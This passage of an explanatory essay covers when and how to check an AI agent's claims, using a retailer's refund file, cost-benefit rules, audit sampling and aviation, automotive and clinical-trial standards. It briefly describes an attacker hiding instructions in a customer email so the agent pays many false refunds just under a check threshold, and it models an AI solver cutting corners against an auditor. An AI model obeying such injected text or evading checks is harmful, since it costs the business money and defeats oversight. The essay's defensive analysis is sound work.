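| Choose the checks in advance | 0% | 1.843 | 38.83% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.219 | 44.17% |

Coverage, the share of cases in which an approved action went ahead, matters because software that blocked everything would also let through no harmful actions. AMV-Guard approved every safe action the agent originally proposed, and some of its coverage came from actions the agent revised after feedback. It spent 33.9% less on checks than the policy that chose its checks in advance. The policy that ran every usable check did much worse on safety because it usually acted once the checks were over, without weighing the remaining risk.

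About 7% of AMV-Guard's runs still ended in harm, mostly because the agent had chosen the wrong action or misunderstood the request, errors that checking stored facts doesn't catch. In a second environment, AppWorld, a simpler version of the software let through harmful actions in 7.89% of cases. Agents completed 28% of the tasks with it and 35.5% without any checks. The rule therefore seems useful for reducing the effort spent on checks, but the perfect safety record in ToolSandbox may not carry over to other tasks.

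The agent could make these decisions itself, but many models are poor at it. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven models 324 scenarios in which they worked with unreliable partners and could pay to test the partners' work. In 32 scenarios, the best first move was not to test. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of these and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all seven models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests would have been worthless even if free. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of the 324 scenarios. The scenarios stated the costs and probabilities, so a program could have worked out the best choice every time. It makes sense to leave this arithmetic to ordinary software, even if a model has to estimate some of the inputs.

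### Using a cheap check to decide when to run an expensive one

A model's opinion costs very little and can help decide which claims need a more expensive check. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) calls the cheap check weak verification and the expensive one strong verification. The weak checker gives each answer a score from 0 to 1. The method rejects answers with low scores, accepts those with high scores, and sends the rest to the strong checker.

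For example, suppose a model estimates the probability *w* that a refund is right. Accepting a wrong refund costs $400, rejecting a right one costs $100, and a strong check costs $20. Accepting therefore costs $400 × (1 − *w*) on average, and rejecting costs $100 × *w*. Accepting is cheapest when *w* is above 0.95, rejecting is cheapest when *w* is below 0.2, and the strong check is cheapest in between.

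Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy has two thresholds like these if the scores are calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right, 60% of those with a score of 0.6 are right, and so on. A weak checker also needs to be sharp, meaning that many of its scores are close to 0 or 1. If 80% of all refunds are right, a checker that gives every refund a score of 0.8 is calibrated but useless, because every refund will go to the strong checker.

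Nobody knows the right thresholds at the start, so the researchers' algorithm adjusts them whenever a strong check reveals whether an answer was right. It also sends a few answers to the strong checker at random, even when their scores are very high or very low. Without these random checks, the weak checker could become overconfident and the algorithm would have no way to detect it.

On small Sudoku puzzles, checking every step with the strong checker solved 44.2% of puzzles and took 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks, 46% fewer. Using the weak checker alone solved 33.6%. The reduction in strong checks was smaller on hard mathematics problems, where the scores were less decisive. The algorithm reached 60% accuracy on these problems with 2 strong checks per problem, while checking everything reached 63.5% with 2.8.

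The algorithm limits error rates only on average across all answers, so it could meet a 5% target overall and still accept a far larger share of the wrong refunds on partly returned orders. The retailer should therefore look at the results for each kind of order separately and send any kind the weak checker handles badly straight to the strong one.

### Checking at the right moment

An agent can be checked at many points during a long task. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) compared several schedules for these checks on 500 programming tasks. At each checked step, the agent proposed up to five different actions and a verifier picked the best. In this first experiment, the verifier was the agent's own model, MiniMax-M2.7.

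| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| All | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Only at the close of the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Checking 4% of steps at the end of the task cost less and solved more tasks than checking every fifth step. The difference in tasks solved could easily be due to chance, because each schedule was run only once and repeated runs without checks varied by about 1.4 percentage points. The difference in cost is clearer, although the figure for end-of-task checks leaves out the cost of the model that identified those steps. The end of the task is also a sensible time to check because many false claims are about whether the work is finished.

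Zou and colleagues then trained a much smaller model to score each proposed action and ask for alternatives only when the score was low. The agent solved 77.20% of tasks with this system and 75.47% without it. The system checked 3.43% of steps and added 9% to the cost, excluding the cost of running the small model. A second agent, based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, improved by a similar amount. These gains are small, but checking every step with the agent's own model more than tripled the cost and barely improved either agent.

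### Checking a random sample

The retailer can also check claims at random. If a fraction α of claims are wrong, a randomly chosen claim is right with probability 1 − α. The chance that *N* independent checks all land on right claims is (1 − α)ᴺ, so the chance of finding at least one wrong claim is

1 − (1 − α)ᴺ.

If 10% of claims are wrong, 29 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong claim, assuming a check always detects an error. If checks detect only some errors, the 10% has to be multiplied by the detection rate.

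*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to companies that run language models for customers and might secretly use a cheaper model. In its example, a company cheats on 10% of requests, and an audit of one of those requests detects the cheating 1% of the time. Each audit of a random request has a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing the company, and about 3,000 audits have a 95% chance. This number doesn't depend on how many requests the company handles. An audit can take 400 to 900 times as long as the original request and still add little to the total computing time, because the auditor needs so few of them. Keeping the necessary records slowed the service by 1% or less.

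That example leaves out false alarms. To avoid accusing an honest company, Guo and colleagues suggest tolerating up to three failed audits a day. By their formula, 3,000 audits then have only about a 35% chance of exposing the cheating on any one day, though it would almost certainly be exposed within a month. The method also assumes that the company can't tell an audit from an ordinary request.

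A better check can be worth more than extra inspectors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 data safeguards and notices a fault in an inspected safeguard 80% of the time. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three. Automated tests could raise the detection rate cheaply, and the auditor could also focus on the safeguards most likely to fail.

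Random checks help someone notice when errors become common, but they don't protect claims outside the sample. If the retailer checks 3% of its payments and the agent wrongly sends $40,000 to a supplier, there is a 97% chance that nobody checks that payment, and a check after the money has gone may be too late. The sample still provides an estimate of *p*. If it suggests that 1% of payments are wrong, an unchecked $40,000 payment has an expected loss of $400, so it is worth spending $20 to check each payment of that size before it goes out.

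### Why people stop checking

The calculations so far treat the error rate as fixed, but people may take less care if they know nobody is likely to check. Game theorists study this as an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, including cases where the party being inspected manipulates the data and the inspector can't inspect everything.

Suppose an inspector earns 10 for catching bad work and each inspection costs 1. If inspections catch all bad work, they are worthwhile only when more than 10% of the work is bad, which is the basic rule again. Once the rate falls below 10%, the inspector does better by not inspecting. Workers can then do bad work without being caught, so the rate rises and inspections become worthwhile again.

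*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses this game for an AI model that solves problems and another that audits it. Suppose the solver gains 2 by cutting corners and loses 10 if caught. The two sides are in balance when the auditor checks 20% of the work and 10% of the work is bad. Doubling the penalty halves the audits to 10%, but the share of bad work stays at 10% because it depends on the auditor's payoffs. The balance is also generally unstable, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards during training. In an experiment with a small coding model, this reduced hallucinations by up to 52%.

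In their model, an AI system responds to audits only because training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. If the retailer's agent isn't learning from the checks, making them less frequent won't cause it to start cutting corners, unless it can tell when someone will check. The people checking its work are more likely to change their behaviour. After 200 correct payment files, a reviewer may well approve the next one without opening it.

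*It Takes Two* (2024) describes this problem, the verifier's dilemma, on blockchains, where strangers check one another's computations. Once cheating is rare enough, a fixed reward for catching it no longer covers the cost of checking. If one claim in 1,000 is wrong and finding it earns $100, each check earns ten cents on average.

One remedy is for the retailer to plant errors by adding a few wrong refunds to the reviewer's copy of the payment file. This would show whether the reviewer is paying attention and provide an estimate of *d*. The retailer would have to keep these refunds from reaching the payment service. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023), which discusses planted errors on blockchains, points out that checkers may look only at work from people they expect to plant them.

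Another remedy is to fix the rate of checks in advance and keep to it even when errors are rare. Avenhaus and colleagues explain that an inspector can take the lead by announcing a strategy and committing to it. A low rate may be enough. In a simulation with AI agents, *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) found that a few random spot-checks kept outcomes about as safe as full audits. The retailer can have software pick a fixed share of payments and hold each one until it has been checked, so the rate won't depend on how motivated staff are.

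### Where the rule breaks down

The rule can fail badly if the estimated error rate, *p*, is wrong. When Wang and colleagues gave AMV-Guard raw confidence scores instead of calibrated probabilities, it ran no checks and let through harmful actions in 65.83% of cases. Calibrating the scores with a tenth of the training data cut this to 3.4%.

Someone with no data can start by calculating the break-even error rate, *c*/(*dL*), which is 7.4% for the refund total. If the true rate could plausibly be higher or lower than this, the retailer should check for a while, because each check also improves its estimate of the rate. A new agent or an unfamiliar task therefore calls for more checks at first than the basic rule suggests.

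If the possible loss from a mistake is unlimited, *pdL* is greater than *c* for any check, however weak or expensive, so the rule can't help anyone choose between checks. If declining is possible and every available check is fallible, the calculation always favours declining. Limiting the loss is usually more practical, and it makes the rule useful again. The retailer could cap the size of each payment, keep backups, or hold the payment file for two days so that someone can still cancel it. If the retailer can't limit the loss, the agent shouldn't be able to take the action on its own.

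A second check adds less when its errors are correlated with those of the first. Suppose two checks of the customer's address are each right 95% of the time, and both confirm it. If their errors are independent, the chance that the address is wrong falls to 0.03%. A potential loss of 10,000 then averages out to 3, so the agent can act. But if both checks consult the same outdated database and always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 0.6%, and the agent should decline.

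Anand and Singh study a cheap test that becomes less reliable whenever the tool it tests does. In their model, the test is a good choice while the tool is probably working properly. As a fault becomes more likely, it can be better to switch to an expensive independent reviewer, or even to stop checking if the reviewer costs too much. They used invented costs and error rates, so the results illustrate the problem without showing how often it occurs.

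A check can also be more valuable when errors are correlated. If the agent has misread the refund rule, all 1,212 refunds may be wrong. It is worth asking a manager to read the rule to protect the whole payment file, though it wouldn't be for a single refund of about $40.

Suppose the retailer checks only refunds above $100. An attacker who can influence the agent, perhaps through instructions hidden in a customer's email, could make it pay 500 false refunds of $99 each, or $49,500 in total. Checking a random 5% of small refunds would almost certainly expose this, but checking at that rate would miss a single false payment 95% of the time. The average error rate doesn't measure this risk, because the attacker chooses the payment. The retailer therefore needs to check every payment that could do serious harm and limit the total the agent can pay out in small refunds.

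### Who pays for the check and who bears the loss

Different people may apply the same rule to the same claim and reach opposite answers, because the person checking often isn't the one a mistake would hurt. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system, or give it to the system and check the result. The worker has to do any checking, but the employer bears most of the loss from errors.

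In the main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer. Suppose avoiding the effort of doing the task by hand is worth 2.5 to the worker, and the employer counts 30% of that. If the worker hands over the task and doesn't check the result, the worker loses 1.4 from the lower success rate but saves 2.5 in effort, a net gain of 1.1. The employer loses 2.6 from the lower success rate and gains only 0.75 from the saved effort.

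A better AI system can make the employer worse off. Suppose a faster worker can do the task with only 1 unit of effort. This worker does it by hand, because handing it over would save 1 but lose 1.4. If the AI system's success rate rises to 70%, handing the task over loses only 0.7, so the worker does that instead, and the success rate the employer gets falls from 75% to 70%. This applies to workers who are bad at spotting the system's mistakes. Those who are good at it have a reason to check, and both they and the employer can benefit.

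These numbers are illustrative. Huang and colleagues also fitted the model to one clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases when working alone. With AI assistance, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time. A difference of two cases could easily be chance, but faster work with lower accuracy is the pattern to look for when people say that AI has made their work faster.

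One remedy they examine is to reward checking directly, which works only if the employer can see that it happened. A recalculation leaves a record, but nobody can tell how carefully a clerk read a payment file. The retailer could also give the clerk paid time for checks, so that the business that benefits pays for them.

The benefit of a check may also go to someone outside the business. *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade* (2025) gives the example of several firms that use machines of the same design. A firm that will replace its machine whatever a test finds has no reason to pay for the test, even though the result could help the next firm. Similarly, the retailer pays to search for a fault in a widely used agent, but finding one can also benefit the agent's other users.

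The conflict is greatest for claim (e), that no other orders are affected. If the claim is wrong, the retailer keeps money that it owes to customers who may never notice. The retailer could profit from the error, so if it counts only its own money, the rule would never justify a check. The retailer should therefore include the customers' losses in *L*. If it won't, a regulator may have to require the check.

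## A procedure for sorting claims, tried on hard cases

Several industries already have rules for when people may rely on software without checking its output. They wrote these rules for ordinary tools such as compilers, but their problem was similar to the retailer's because nobody can check everything and some unnoticed errors do far more harm than others.

### Aircraft software

DO-178C is the main standard for software on aircraft. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts following it as one way, though not the only one, to meet its requirements (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017). Developers assign each piece of software a level based on how much harm its failure could do, with Level A for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident.

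If a tool takes over a task that the standard requires, and nobody verifies its output, the developers have to qualify the tool. This means gathering evidence that it is reliable enough for that task. The aim, as quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, is confidence "at least equivalent to that of the processes" the tool replaces. A companion standard, DO-330, defines five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. The level depends on the tool's possible effect and the level of the software, according to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools.

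| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error, because its output becomes part of the aircraft's software (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when developers also use its result to drop or reduce other checks (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no effect on other checks (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

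The same tool can therefore need different levels of qualification in different projects. A program that checks whether code follows a coding standard normally needs only TQL-5. If developers of level A software also use its result to justify skipping another check, it needs TQL-4. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that DO-178C relies on several filters to catch errors, so removing one means relying more on the tool. Developers who can't produce the evidence for TQL-4 may still use the tool at TQL-5, but they can then rely on its result only for what it directly checked.

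According to FAS, a forum on aeronautical software, tools that test another tool may also need qualification if nobody verifies their output, at every level except TQL-5.

### Road vehicles

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, accounts more explicitly for the chance that someone will catch an error. Engineers first decide whether a malfunction in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part or fail to detect one. They then rate their confidence that other measures would prevent or detect the malfunction. The software company itemis shows how the two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

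| Could the tool introduce or miss an error? | Confidence that something else would prevent or detect it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No (TI1) | Any | TCL1, no qualification |
| Yes (TI2) | High (TD1) | TCL1, no qualification |
| Yes (TI2) | Medium (TD2) | TCL2, qualification |
| Yes (TI2) | All other cases (TD3) | TCL3, the most rigorous qualification |

Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* points out that TD3, often described as "low" confidence, covers every case in which nobody has justified a better rating. An engineer who doesn't know whether anyone would notice an error therefore has to assume that nobody would.

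*The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) gives the example of a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the processor. If engineers verify those instructions by hand, they can relax or drop the requirements on the compiler. For TCL3 tools used for the most safety-critical parts of a car, the standard more strongly recommends testing the tool or developing it under a safety standard than relying on its record of past use.

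### Clinical trials

Clinical trial statisticians often use double programming, in which two people write separate programs from the same analysis plan and compare the results. The UK medicines regulator accepts this and several methods that take less work, such as reviewing the code and comparing its output with the raw data. Gamble, Lewis and colleagues worked with UK trials units to decide which programs need which method (*Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming*, 2023).

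| Program's purpose | Impact of an error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Assign patients to treatments at random | Catastrophic | Always validate; testing the output may be enough if the method is already validated |
| Explore the data | Minor | None |
| Find errors in the data | Moderate | Test on data altered to contain errors |
| Derive new variables or decide which patients to include | Major | Double programming if complex; otherwise code review and comparison with raw data |
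| Monitor the trial | Major | Double programming for safety, the main outcome and other key decisions; none for simple recruitment counts |
| Produce interim and final results | Major or catastrophic | Double programming for safety, the main outcome and complex secondary outcomes |

Many organisations don't sort their programs this carefully. Of the 31 trials units that answered a survey by Gamble and colleagues, 24 used double programming, but only three had considered its use in a formal risk assessment. Finnemeyer and Phares report in *Next Generation QC Workflow Optimization* that drug companies and their contractors seem to use it for all their standard datasets. The paper recommends giving priority to outputs where errors are both likely and serious.

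Randall and Coar also describe the weaknesses of double programming. It takes two programmers, and both may misunderstand the same plan. The second programmer can usually see the first one's results and may work backwards to reproduce them, including any mistakes. Even with full double programming, they warn, "mistakes still happen".

### What fails to carry over to agents

Tool qualification relies on testing a tool in advance. This works for a compiler because the same input gives the same output, so a passed test shows what the compiler will do with that input next time. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains that this method fails for AI systems that choose their words partly at random, since they can pass a test once and fail the same test later.

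Qualification also depends on the tool staying the same. Under DO-330, a changed tool needs requalification, at least for the parts the change affects. If only its operating environment changes, the user has to show that the new environment is equivalent. But a provider may update a hosted model without notice, and an agent's environment changes with every new prompt, file and tool.

Tests can still show how often an agent makes mistakes. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, calculates how many tests this takes, using the formula for random samples. If 299 independent checks find no errors, the error rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 error-free checks. The result applies only to one version of the agent doing one recurring kind of work, and it can't show that any particular claim is right.

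Judging a tool by its use and by who would catch its errors also works well for agents. By ISO 26262's criteria, an agent that fills in a payment file nobody checks would belong at TCL3. It is hard to qualify an agent to that standard, but much easier to check the payment file. The checking program is an ordinary deterministic tool, so the retailer can test it in the traditional way.

### An ordered procedure

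The following procedure combines these rules with the evidence on agents' errors, checkers and costs. No standards body has adopted it, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **What action depends on the claim, and can anyone undo it?** If nobody will act on the claim, mark it as unchecked and stop. If the action is hard to undo, look for a cheap way to make it reversible, such as holding a payment for two days.
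2. **Would an error surface before it did harm?** If so, act and watch for it. A broken page on a test website is obvious, and fixing it costs little. If nobody knows whether an error would surface, assume that it wouldn't.
3. **Does a deterministic check settle the claim itself, or only something near it?** Write down exactly what a pass would establish, and compare that with the claim someone will act on.
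4. **Can the checker's inputs come from somewhere other than the agent?** If they can't, a pass shows only that the result follows from what the agent supplied.
5. **Does the check pay?** Compare its cost with the loss it is likely to prevent. If it pays, run it before acting.
6. **If no check will do, narrow the claim, ask a person or decline to act.** A narrower claim goes back to the third question. A person needs either evidence that the agent lacked or the authority to make the decision.

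The first two questions take little time and should settle many claims. Cost comes fifth because a check's value depends on what it would detect. For example, adding up the payment file might cost $1 and catch 5% of the errors in the refund total. At the earlier estimates (a one-in-five chance of a $3,000 loss), this would save about $30 on average. The check is well worth doing, but it doesn't show whether the retailer owes the money.

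Asking six questions about every claim would take too much work. Gamble and colleagues acknowledge that risk assessment requires experienced staff and could add bureaucracy. The retailer should therefore decide once for each kind of claim, such as "refund totals above $1,000", and reuse that decision until the agent, the data or the stakes change.

Tan's framework is the closest existing scheme. For each unit of engineering work, it specifies whether AI should take part and what has to happen before anyone uses the output: a deterministic check, a statistically tested check or a decision by an authorised person. Tan tried it on the design of part of an aircraft wing. An AI-written program that defined the part's shape passed all 23 deterministic checks at the first attempt. Ordinary engineering software then calculated the stresses, which looked acceptable. But there wasn't enough evidence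 that the figures would hold up in a more detailed calculation, so the affected criteria went to an engineer instead of passing. This was a single case, which Tan ran, but it shows why people should decide what evidence a pass requires before they see the result.

### The six refund claims

| Claim | Check | Input source | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) It read all twelve files | Compare the access log with the list of files | File server | Check only if the recalculation gives a different result | No payment depends on it, and the recalculation doesn't use these files |
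| (b) The tests passed | Rerun them on the script and on a copy with a deliberate mistake | The script, with expected results worked out by hand | Skip, unless the retailer will reuse the script | The script runs once, and another program checks its results |
| (c) The refunds total $48,317.20 | Apply the refund rule and subtract refunds already paid | Order system and payment provider | Recalculate before paying | Overpaid customers are unlikely to complain |
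| (d) These 1,212 orders are affected | Compare the two lists order by order | Order system | Check with the same program | The totals could match even if the lists differ |
| (e) No others are affected | Apply the rule to every order | Order system, plus any separate sales records | Check with the same program | Customers may never notice that the retailer owes them money |
| (f) A rounding fault was the cause | Run the orders through a corrected copy of the billing system | Order system and billing software | Mark as untested; check before anyone changes the billing system | The test could cost $2,500, and the refunds don't depend on it |

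So once a manager has settled the refund rule, one program checks (c), (d) and (e). It would reject $48,317.20 if the payment provider's records included the refunds that shop staff had already made through the till.

Claims (a) and (b) become useful if the program and the agent disagree. For instance, a missing August file would explain why every missing order is from August.

The mark on (f) has to stay with the claim, because otherwise an engineer might find the explanation in the report six months later and start rewriting the rounding code.

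### "This contract is low-risk"

Suppose an agent reviews a supplier's contract for a retailer and reports that it is low-risk. If the contract is for $300 of packaging a month and the retailer can cancel at any time, a manager can reasonably sign it after a quick look. A three-year warehouse contract worth $400,000 needs more than a quick look, because the retailer could be stuck with a bad one.

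No program can settle whether the warehouse contract is low-risk, because "low-risk" isn't an exact condition. Tan points out that competent experts may legitimately disagree about whether some work meets its requirements. The agent can make narrower claims, for example that clause 9 limits the retailer's liability to $20,000 and clause 14 lets it leave with 60 days' notice. A program can confirm that these clauses appear word for word in the version the manager is about to sign, but not whether clause 23 overrides clause 9, so a lawyer should read the whole contract. The manager then decides whether the risk is acceptable.

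A company that handles thousands of similar contracts could instead have lawyers review a random sample without seeing the agent's verdicts. If the agent calls 60% of contracts low-risk, a sample of about 500 would contain the 299 "low-risk" verdicts needed to show an error rate below 1%, provided the lawyers agreed with all of them. A retailer that signs ten contracts a year has too few for this method.

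### A chain of 100 claims

Some conclusions hold only if every claim behind them is true. Suppose an agent's conclusion depends on 100 claims, each 99.5% likely to be right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

There is therefore only a 61% chance that every claim behind the conclusion is true, although anyone who spot-checked a few would probably find nothing wrong. For that chance to reach 95%, the agent could make no more than about one error in 1,950 claims.

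The 61% depends on the errors being independent. The chance that all the claims were true would be 50% if no two errors ever occurred in the same chain, and 99.5% if the errors always occurred together. So correlated errors can make a chain more likely to be entirely correct, but when it fails, many claims may be wrong at once.

The best remedy is to check the conclusion directly, as the programmer does with the refund total. When that isn't possible, checking the individual claims can help a great deal. If checks caught 90% of the errors and the agent corrected them, the chance that all 100 claims were true would rise from 61% to 95%.

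You may not need to check every claim. Suppose 90 of the claims are simple lookups that are 99.9% reliable, and the other ten are interpretations that are 95.9% reliable. The average is still 99.5%, and the chance that all are true is about 60%. Checking and correcting only the ten interpretations could raise that chance to 91%.

### A high-stakes claim with no checker

Suppose an agent tells a retailer that nobody uses an old customer database, so the retailer can delete it. No program can confirm this, because someone may need the database for a purpose that has left no trace.

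The retailer can use the access log to confirm a narrower claim, such as that no one has opened the database in the past 90 days. That isn't enough to justify deletion, since the accounts department might use it once a year for tax returns. A manager who knows about the tax returns could settle the matter, but approval from one who knows no more than the agent would add no evidence. Tan similarly argues that a person's recorded approval establishes who took responsibility for a decision, not that it was right.

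Changing the action is better. The retailer can block access to the database and keep a backup for 15 months. If the accounts department needs the database, someone will complain and the retailer can restore it. The claim is still unchecked, but a mistake would now cause an afternoon's inconvenience, and the backup takes up some storage.

Some actions can't be made reversible. If an agent concludes that a children's toy is safe to sell and there is no adequate way to test it, the retailer shouldn't sell the toy. Declining can be expensive, and the agent will sometimes have been right, but the retailer can't know when.

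### A model that almost never errs

As agents improve, expensive checks will often cost more than they save. If only one refund total in 10,000 were wrong, a $200 recalculation that catches 90% of errors would pay for itself only if a wrong total cost more than $2.2 million on average. A one-cent automatic check that catches the same share of errors would pay for itself if the average loss were above $111.

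False alarms strengthen the objection. Suppose an agent makes a million claims, of which 100 are wrong. A checker that catches 90 of these but rejects 1% of the right claims would raise 9,999 false alarms. A person who spent five minutes on each alarm would spend more than nine hours for each real error found, and would probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before then. A program that tests an exact condition on good data raises far fewer false alarms, so it can still be worth using when a model checker no longer is.

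However, the retailer needs evidence that its agent is this reliable. By Tan's formula, showing an error rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checked claims without an error, and the provider may replace the model before the retailer has checked that many. After 300 checks without an error, the true rate could still be close to 1%. At that rate, the $200 recalculation is worth its cost when an error would lose the retailer more than about $22,000. The retailer would need new evidence for a new version of the agent, though it could reasonably start with a smaller sample if the old version had done well.

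The retailer can stop routinely recalculating small refunds, but it should still check large payments, unusual orders and a few claims chosen at random, because an agent that is reliable on average may do one kind of task badly.

### What a "verified" label does to the reader

Another objection is that checks make people careless. Once a report is labeled "verified", readers may stop looking for errors that the check couldn't detect. Good evidence supports this concern. Tan cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that both experts and beginners rely too heavily on automation, and that training alone doesn't prevent the resulting errors. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, right or wrong.

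A check can do more harm than good. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the errors in unlabelled payment files, but only a tenth of those in files marked "verified". If the program that applies the label catches 80% of errors, the program and reviewer together miss 18%, compared with 50% for the reviewer alone. If the program catches only 30%, they miss 63%, and the retailer would be better off without it. With these numbers, the program has to catch at least 44% of errors to make up for the reviewer's loss of attention.

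Aviation's stricter rule for tools that replace other checks is a sensible response to this problem. If people read a payment file less carefully because a program has passed it, the program has to be good enough to justify that, even if nobody officially cancelled the human review.

The label should also be specific, because "verified" could mean almost anything. "Recalculated from the order system on 3 March; till refunds not included; cause not tested" takes a few seconds longer to read, but the manager then knows what to ask about. It also helps if reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. A manager who has written down that refunds should come to roughly $15,000 is more likely to question $48,317.20, however it is labelled.
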